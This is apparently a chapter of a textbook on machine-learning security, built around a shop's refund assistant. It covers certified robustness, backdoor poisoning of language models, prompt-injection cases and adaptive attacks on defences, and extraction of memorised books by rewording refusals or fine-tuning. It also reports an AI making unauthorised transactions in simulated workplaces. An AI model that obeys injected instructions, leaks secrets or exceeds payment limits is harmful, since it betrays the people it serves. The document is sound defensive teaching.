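*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a limit on every attack of a certain kind, including attacks not yet invented. The method turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To label an image $x$, a program makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most frequent label.

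Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most likely label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image $x+d$ with

$$\|d\|_2 < R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the certified radius, $\|d\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

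The proof works because the noisy copies of $x$ and those of a nearby image overlap heavily, so a label very common among the first cannot be rare among the second. In the worst case, a change of length $r$ lowers the probability of the top label to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and raises that of the runner-up to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. The two probabilities are equal exactly when $r=R$.

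For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. An attacker who stays inside this radius could change a single value by up to 0.64, a drastic change to one colour of one pixel, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and change each by only 0.012. The RobustBench attacks may change every value by 0.031, which adds up to a distance of about 1.74, so this certificate does not cover all of them.

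A program cannot compute the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, this limits the radius to about 1.23, even after running the model 1,000 times for one image. More noise could extend the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to label, which lowers $p_A$.

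### Formal verification of networks

Formal verification tries to prove, without changing the network, that a stated property holds for every input in a region. Most tools calculate bounds on the values inside the network, layer by layer. For example, suppose a small network takes one input $x$ between −1 and 1, computes $a=\max(0,x)$ and $b=\max(0,-x)$, and outputs $a+b$. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so a tool that bounds them separately can prove only that their sum is at most 2. If the tool splits the input range at zero, however, $b$ is 0 on one side and $a$ is 0 on the other. The sum is therefore at most 1 on both sides, which proves the property.

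Splitting also makes large networks hard to verify. If $n$ units inside a network each need a split, there may be up to $2^n$ cases, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 units. The best tools avoid most of these cases by calculating tighter bounds, but they often run under a time limit and may stop without an answer.

An annual competition shows what developers of neural network verification tools attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets of test problems, up from seven tools and 25 sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The largest network in the 2026 problems is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though its inclusion does not mean that any tool proved anything about it.

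Parameter counts alone can also be misleading. One set of problems contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their input values vary. The set for vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with most language models, uses networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Language models commonly have billions of parameters, so a proof about all the emails that the shop's assistant might receive is far beyond current methods.

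Even a finished proof depends on the computer's arithmetic, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the running network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict on an input very close to the limit may change with numerical details of how the network runs. The tools also differ in rigour. SobolBox can report that a property holds after sampling inputs, and its own description calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

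### What a certificate covers

A robustness certificate from either method shows that the label stays the same near one particular input, but that label may be wrong. If the classifier labels the photograph of the intact vase "damaged", a certificate for that photograph guarantees that every nearby photograph will get the same wrong label.

To look for wrong answers in robust models, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels. Each classifier agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

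An average near 50 percent follows from the design, because exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers can match any given answer. The result for 17 other robust models is more informative because they played no part in generating the images. These models agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent agreement among people. The figures show that people can largely agree about an image that robust models get wrong, but they don't predict everyday accuracy, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult images.

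An attacker may also make changes that fall outside the radius. The customer can photograph his vase from another angle or send a picture of somebody else's broken vase, and no limit on pixel changes applies to either. With text, even a tiny radius can be too large. "The parcel has now arrived" and "The parcel has not arrived" differ by one letter, but the shop should treat them differently. A certificate that guaranteed the same decision after any one-letter change would therefore guarantee the wrong decision for one of them.

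A certificate is more useful if something outside the model limits the attacker's changes, or if a program checks the certificate for each input as it arrives. The shop could calculate the radius around every photograph and send those with a small radius to staff. If the radius exceeds the largest change the attacker can make, the unaltered photograph would have received the same label. *Security and Privacy* describes such checks as requiring a great deal of computation, and they still depend on an assumption about the attacker.

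Verification can avoid that assumption when a network is small and has few inputs. The competition includes aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. A tool can sometimes prove a property of such a network over the whole range of inputs instead of around one example. The competition's new specification language can also express conditions on two runs of the same network, so it covers some hyperproperties. If the shop scored customers for fraud with a small network, it might prove that the score never falls when the number of previous refund claims rises and all other inputs stay the same. The proof would hold for all customers in the range, however they behave, although they could still lie about the numbers they supply.

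### Poisoning

Poisoning changes the model instead of the input. Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which mainly threatens availability. Targeted poisoning makes the model give the output the attacker wants for a particular input. It may also create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Developers can easily miss a backdoor because their test data don't contain the trigger, so the model's measured accuracy stays the same.

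Most known cases are simple. Kästner describes a 2015 case in which an antivirus company alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make antisemitic statements within a day of its release.

A more patient fraudster could order cheap goods, break them, and put the same odd phrase into every complaint. If staff refund him each time and the shop trains its next model on these emails, the model may learn to associate the phrase with refunds. He could then use the phrase in a complaint about an expensive vase and get a refund up to the limit in I1.

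Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. This would protect models trained on very large datasets, because the attacker would need to supply more examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and generally trained the larger ones on more text.

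Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data, then tested whether the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish by measuring how unpredictable its text was. They counted an increase of 50 on this measure as a successful attack. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

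Producing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure during training. A trigger that made a model switch from English to German gave similar results, although further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. The experiments did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. More complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, may require more examples.

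In another of their experiments, which is closer to the shop's situation, the team trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that more than a million honest emails would dilute a few hundred malicious ones. However, its fraudster has a harder task than the researchers, because he writes only the complaints and needs staff to write the replies he wants.

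### Provenance and certified defences against poisoning

Provenance records show where each training example came from and who has changed it since. Together with digital signatures, they can ensure that developers train on exactly the data a known source supplied. If the shop later identifies a fraudster, it can find all his emails, remove them and retrain the model. Kästner warns that detailed records may conflict with promises of anonymity.

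But authentic data may still be malicious. The fraudster's complaints came from his own account, and a record of a public web page does not show whether its last editor was honest. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 percent of a typical training collection. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. Developers can also search for unusual examples and delete them. This would probably catch pages of random words, but the fraudster's complaints look like any other complaint.

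Certified defences limit what poisoned examples can do, whatever they contain. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate groups by a fixed rule, trained one classifier on each group, and let the classifiers vote. An added example enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, then $r$ added examples cannot change the result as long as

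$$n_A-r>n_B+r,\quad\text{that is,}\quad r<\frac{n_A-n_B}{2}.$$

Suppose the shop trains 101 classifiers, each on a separate share of its emails, to decide whether a complaint deserves a refund, and they vote 80 to 21. Adding any 29 emails to the training data could not have reversed this decision, though the decision could still be wrong. To withstand 250 added emails, the shop would need at least 501 classifiers, all in agreement, and each would learn from only about one email in 500. The shop could group the emails by sender, so that all emails from one address affect a single vote, but an attacker can open many addresses.

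The vote also protects only against tampering with the data that the shop divides among the classifiers. If all 501 classifiers start from the same purchased language model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote, and some backdoors are provably hard to detect by examining the model.

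## Integrity of actions when instructions are hidden in data

An evasion attack makes a classifier return a wrong label. The refund assistant also acts on what its language model writes, so an attacker who wants a payment can put an instruction into an email, and the model may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, requires neither gradients nor access to the training data. It threatens requirement I1, which forbids refunds above 50 euros without staff approval and refunds to anyone but the original payer.

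### From an email to a payment

Suppose a customer paid 400 euros for a vase, which arrived intact. He writes a complaint and includes a fake note from the shop's finance department, with an instruction for the assistant to refund the full price.

When the email arrives, the program that runs the model joins several texts end to end: the developers' instructions, a description of the tools the model may request, the email and, once fetched, the order record. (If a person were giving the assistant tasks at a keyboard, that person's request would go in as well.) Special markers show where each part begins. The program cuts the whole text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model therefore receives a single sequence of numbers, $t_1,\dots,t_n$, from which it calculates the probability of every possible next token:

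$$P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_n).$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the output is complete.

The formula doesn't record who wrote each token. The markers between the parts are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples what difference they should make. The developers' refund rules and the customer's forged note therefore affect the model in the same way, by making some outputs more likely and others less likely. If the note makes a request for 400 euros likely enough that the model outputs one, the program passes it to the payment service, the service pays, and I1 is false even though everyone has kept to the access rules.

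The shop can't solve this by having the model ignore every instruction in an email, because some are requests the assistant should act on, such as a customer's "please refund the vase but still send the lamp". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that agents in general often need instructions they come across during a task, such as the description of a new tool. The model therefore has to judge which instructions it should follow.

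Researchers call an injection direct when the person using the model tries to override the developers' instructions, and indirect when the command arrives in material from someone else. The shop mainly faces indirect injection, through emails and the delivery-note field.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products. In one, ChatGPT's desktop application read a document or web page that an attacker controlled. The text caused the application to store false instructions in its long-term memory and then send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. In another, text hidden in a code file led the programming assistant Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through a command that its designers had mistakenly exempted from human approval.

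### The confused deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns security specialists against the tempting comparison between the two attacks. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. If the visitor types SQL, the database may execute it, which may let the visitor read or change everything stored there.

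Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out what the command does before filling the blank with the visitor's text, which it treats only as a value. The shop can therefore be sure that nothing typed into its search box will become a command, even without knowing what attackers will type.

This works because databases process commands and values differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, because there is only ever the "next token". He considers it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

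David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a component with special permissions that someone without those permissions gets to act on their behalf. The refund assistant fits this description. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix a confused deputy by making it check each request against the permissions of whoever made it. That fix fails here because a refund request from the model comes with no reliable record of whose words produced it. He therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

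His argument shows that nothing enforces a boundary between commands and data in the model's input, which rules out the kind of assurance that a parameterised query provides. It doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, because a model can still learn to tell commands from data most of the time. The success rate has to be measured by experiment. Whether any procedure could separate the two perfectly is a mathematical question, which the impossibility results address.

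### Defences at the model level

Most work on lowering that rate has tried to teach the model the missing boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train it on examples in which an email contains a command and the correct output disregards it. They usually rank the sources, so that developers' instructions outweigh a user's and both outweigh retrieved text. This training changes the model's parameters, which changes the probabilities of its outputs. It makes a forged note less likely to produce a refund request, but no rule sets that probability to zero.

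Marking the data changes only the input, so it takes little effort and works with a model that the shop has bought and cannot retrain. The program can put tags around the email or repeat the developers' instructions after it. An attacker may imitate the tags. The program can strip out the imitations, but the protection still depends on the model giving the genuine tags the intended weight.

A detection classifier is a separate model that reads the email first and blocks it if it looks like an injection. The assistant's model is unchanged, but the system now has another learned component that can make errors. If the shop sets the classifier to block anything that resembles an instruction, it will also block genuine complaints, which are full of requests. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same command.

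A more radical approach changes the model's architecture. In most language models, the word "refund" enters the network as the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whoever wrote it. Designers can alter the embedding of every token that comes from an email, so that a customer's "refund" differs from the developers' "refund". The program makes this change based on the source of the text, so an attacker can't undo it by writing something in the email. This approach comes closest to a parameterised query, but it separates the developers' text from the email only at the input. Later layers combine information from all the tokens, and the email has to influence the output for the assistant to be useful. Training alone still determines how far that influence goes.

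*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around separation of instructions and data that relies on the model. The paper offers no proof, but experiments up to 2025 support the conjecture well.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the original tests, attack success rates against most of these defences were near zero, but those tests usually used a fixed set of known attacks or an automated method that nobody had adapted to the defence.

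The team used adaptive attacks instead. Each attack ran in a loop that proposed malicious texts, tried them against the defended model, scored the results and used the best texts to produce the next batch. One version calculated gradients, which proved unreliable for text. Another had a language model write the attacks and trained it further after each score. A third kept a population of texts and had a language model vary the most successful ones. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

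| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets trusted text apart from the rest with markers | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98%, depending on the method |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
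| StruQ | Trains the model to disregard commands in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injection, including in agents | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Every case tested |
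| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to obtain forbidden content. The other defences address prompt injection, and earlier tests of some of them had given very different results. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, the standard attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

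The human attackers did even better than the programs. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. This combined result from several hundred people does not show that any one of them could have succeeded in every scenario, but it is still relevant to a public inbox because anyone can send messages to it.

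The detectors failed because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes about a policy or procedure, with no obvious sign of hostility. A detector could catch them only by also blocking many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attackers, although combining several did not stop the adaptive attacks.

The percentages don't predict how often a real attack would succeed. The tests differed between defences, so the table doesn't rank them. The attackers had large computing budgets, and the automated search could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a careful shop would keep secret. The team wanted to know whether a defence would hold at all, and followed the usual assumption in computer security that the attacker knows the design. I1 makes the same assumption about the shop's attacker. By that standard all twelve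 defences failed, as did most of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018.

### Success rates in 2026

Some developers have since built adaptive attackers into training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. Training rewarded the attacker for each successful injection and the defenders for resisting it and completing their original task, so each side had to keep improving. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. One class of direct attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

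In a reconstruction of an earlier contest, the program GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13 percent, so testers can no longer assume that people are the strongest attackers.

Published attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what they count. OpenAI's internal tests count single queries, so a rate of 1 percent means that one malicious query in a hundred worked. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, reports how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once within a given number of attempts, averaged over different kinds of harmful action. The same model gets a higher figure on that measure because an attacker who fails fourteen times and succeeds on the fifteenth attempt still counts as successful.

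Gray Swan collected its attacks in public contests. In one, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026). At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

The figures below come from five sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, which the company calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed, with GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a matching figure for Sol. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for Anthropic's Claude models and their competitors. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and covered Opus 4.8 in a later article.

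| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% of queries | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% of queries | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% per scenario | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% per scenario | OpenAI |
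| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 20.0% per scenario | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 16.5% per scenario | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's attacks | 1; 15 | 0.5%; 5.5% per scenario | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% per scenario | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks in a coding environment | 1 | 7.03% of attempts; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
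| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks through a graphical interface | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |

The two companies report different success rates for Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0 and 20.0 percent. They may have used different selections of attacks or different settings, so a buyer cannot conclude from the rates of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 8.5 percent for Astra that Opus 5 resists injection four times as well. Comparisons within one company's figures are safer. In those, attacks succeeded about a third as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol, and a little over a third as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8.

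The setting in which a model runs can affect its resistance to hidden instructions more than the choice of model does. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the attacker usually succeeded at least once in 200 attempts. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly overestimate the security of an assistant that works through web pages.

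OpenAI's figure of 0.21 percent should also be read with care because the company trained Astra against attackers like GPT-Red, then measured it with GPT-Red's automated tests. Gray Swan's attacks provide a more independent check, but the 1,810 that OpenAI used came from contests in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release in September, and nobody had adapted them to the finished model. Nasr and colleagues warned about fixed tests of this kind.

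A perfect score on known attacks can be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives the new release of GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 on known injections that arrive through connected services. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 20 to 27 percent of scenarios against a model also called GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may have been a different release. By September, OpenAI had dropped the older test because recent models had saturated it.

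### The case that better models will suffice

Even with these reservations, attack success rates have fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt and 33.6 percent of the time within ten. For Opus 5, the rate is 2.0 percent within fifteen attempts, though on a different set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". OpenAI says its own gains came without any loss of ability or more refusals of legitimate requests.

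Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", also describes a public challenge that resembles the shop's situation. Anyone could email an agent that ran on Opus 4.6, an older model, and try to make it reveal a secret. A few lines of instructions told the agent never to do so in response to anything in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. Few people would have predicted this from the results of *The Attacker Moves Second*.

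For many uses, such resistance may be enough. If an assistant only drafts replies and staff read them, a successful injection typically wastes a minute of someone's time. Some failures would also be acceptable in the refund assistant once a check outside the model enforces I1. If it received 1,000 hostile emails in a month and 0.2 percent of them worked, the shop would lose about two refunds of at most 50 euros each, which could only go to the cards that paid for the orders. The shop probably loses more to customers who lie about broken vases, and a better model would be a reasonable way to reduce the loss from injections further.

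Without the check, the same two successes could cost the shop any amount the attackers put into the requests. The low success rate limits how often the shop pays wrongly but not how much it pays, and I1 forbids even one such payment. Similarly, despite the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison would not recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

The shop also cannot rely on the measured rate. A test measures how often certain attacks succeeded, and the next attacker will choose his own. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3 percent. Attackers do not choose at random, however, and because emails cost almost nothing to send, they can make many attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

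Attackers can also practise on a simulation or a copy before attacking the real system. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and tried out its messages on a simulation. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. If thousands of shops use the same model, an attacker can develop an email on his own copy and send it to all of them.

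In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The statement predates the 2026 models, but the comparison is still a good one. Shops trust employees who sometimes fall for fraud, but they also limit what an employee can pay out without a second signature. They set these limits even for people they consider careful, because a careful person can still be deceived.

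Such a limit also covers wrong payments that no attacker caused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8 percent, or 4.3 percent when its instructions specified when to ask for approval. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 38.0 and 7.4 percent, respectively.

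## Confidentiality of training data, prompts and records

The refund limit protects the shop's money even when an injection succeeds, but it does not help meet requirement C1, which forbids any customer's record from reaching another customer. Unlike a payment, which a bank can sometimes recall, a disclosed address cannot be taken back.

A secret can be in a model's weights (also called parameters) or in its context, the text the model reads while it writes a reply. The model itself may also be a secret that a competitor or a fraudster wants to copy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) argues that any privacy evaluation must specify where the data are, because each location needs its own protection. For instance, training that prevents memorisation doesn't stop a search tool from fetching a stranger's file. The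 shop therefore divides C1 into one requirement for the weights and one for the context, and adds a third for the model itself.

| Location | What the shop wants to protect | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two years of old emails | Nobody who examines the model can learn more than a stated amount about one customer's emails |
| Context | Order records | When the model writes to a customer, its context contains no other customer's record |
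| The model itself | The classifier that judges photographs of broken goods | Nobody can build a close copy from its answers for less than a stated cost |

### Memorisation and membership inference

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store it in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses this difference. A successful extraction shows that the model memorised the text, but an attempt can fail on memorised text if the attacker uses the wrong prompt.

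Language models memorise training data because training rewards them for predicting the next token. General knowledge of English helps a model predict most of a complaint about a late parcel, but not the order number. The model can only get better at predicting that number by storing it, which is more likely if the number appears many times in the training data.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on it. This can be damaging even if the attacker extracts no text. For example, if all the training emails came from customers with a faulty hearing aid, learning that a customer's email was among them reveals that the customer had one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method. The attacker trains many imitations of the target model, called shadow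 models, some with the record and some without it, and then checks which group's outputs are more like the target's.

The method works less well on large language models, which are trained on most of their text only a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It succeeded, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random training record than to a random record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. This result is only limited reassurance for the shop, which trains on a much smaller collection, probably several times over. An attack with modest average performance can also identify a few records almost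 with certainty.

Reconstruction lies between membership inference and extraction. The attacker knows part of a record and works out the rest, though not necessarily word for word. If he knows that Bob from Leeds complained about a medical product, he can put each product's name into the same sentence and see which version the model assigns the highest probability.

### Books recovered from language models

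Much of the recent evidence on extraction comes from books, since researchers can compare a model's output with the published text. Research on extraction began in 2021 with short passages. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever, and the longest passage they recovered was just over 4,000 characters.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

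$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{50}\Pr(t_i\mid \text{the 50 given tokens and } t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

They counted the passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is demanding, because even a model that gave every token a probability of 90 percent would produce the whole passage only about 0.5 percent of the time. They then moved 10 characters further into the book and repeated the calculation.

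Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Passages that it had at least a 1 percent probability of reproducing covered 91 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, compared with 0.4 percent of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words alone. The method found only copyright notices and popular quotations in books published after the model's training, so chance cannot explain the other results.

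The same model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the collection that contained these books. If a developer reported only that average, readers would not learn that anyone could recover an entire novel. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested a random sample of old emails, found a low average, and concluded that Bob's were safe.

Companies that sell access to a model also train it to refuse such requests and often filter its output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested these protections on four commercial models. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If a model refused, a program varied the spelling and word order of the instruction until one version worked. The program then repeatedly prompted the model for more text. The researchers counted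 only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order. The table gives their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| Model | Varied instructions needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
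| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Each row describes a single run, with settings chosen separately for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models. Most of the experiments on other copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. The attempt on a novel published after all four models were trained failed at the first step, as it should have. The researchers ran the tests in August and September 2025, and the developers have since released newer models. GPT-4.1 recited the first chapter and then refused to go on, but it produced further passages when the researchers started again from later chapters, so the model still held text that it had refused to produce.

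In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got around refusals by fine-tuning three commercial models, that is, training the finished models further on new examples. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books not in those examples. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

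Cooper rejects the percentages but accepts the long passages as genuine. The percentages count every match of five or more words, while researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording, and the models had 100 attempts at each excerpt. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on a novel after fine-tuning on artificial stories. Liu and colleagues treated this result as almost no extraction.

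Liu and colleagues' breakdown of matches by length partly supports this criticism. When they fine-tuned the models on one author's work and tested them on other authors' work, 77 percent of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words. But there were exceptions, such as the children's novel *Coraline*, where matches of more than 50 words covered 69 percent of the book.

Their experiment with Llama 3.1 405B matters more to the shop than the disputed percentages. The developer has released two versions of this model, one from before the training that turns it into an assistant and one from after. The earlier version reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. Assistant training suppressed most of this, but fine-tuning on one novelist's books brought much of it back. If the shop trains its model not to repeat old emails, somebody who obtains the weights may be able to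 undo that training with similar fine-tuning.

A model is much less likely to reproduce an ordinary email than a famous novel, which appears in many copies and is widely quoted. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between a book's popularity and how much of it the models reproduced. The shop can reduce its risk further by deleting duplicates, card numbers and addresses before training. But it can't easily find every secret, because a sentence about a husband's illness, for example, follows no pattern that a program could search for.

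### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training, without anybody having to identify which records are sensitive. Let $T$ be a training procedure that makes random choices, so that the same data can lead to different models. Let $X$ be a dataset that contains Bob's record and $X'$ the same dataset without it. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

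$$\Pr[T(X)\in B]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(X')\in B]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $X'$ exchanged, whichever record we remove. A small $\varepsilon$ means that training produces any given kind of model with nearly the same probability with or without Bob. The term $\delta$ allows for a small extra difference, and developers choose a tiny value for it.

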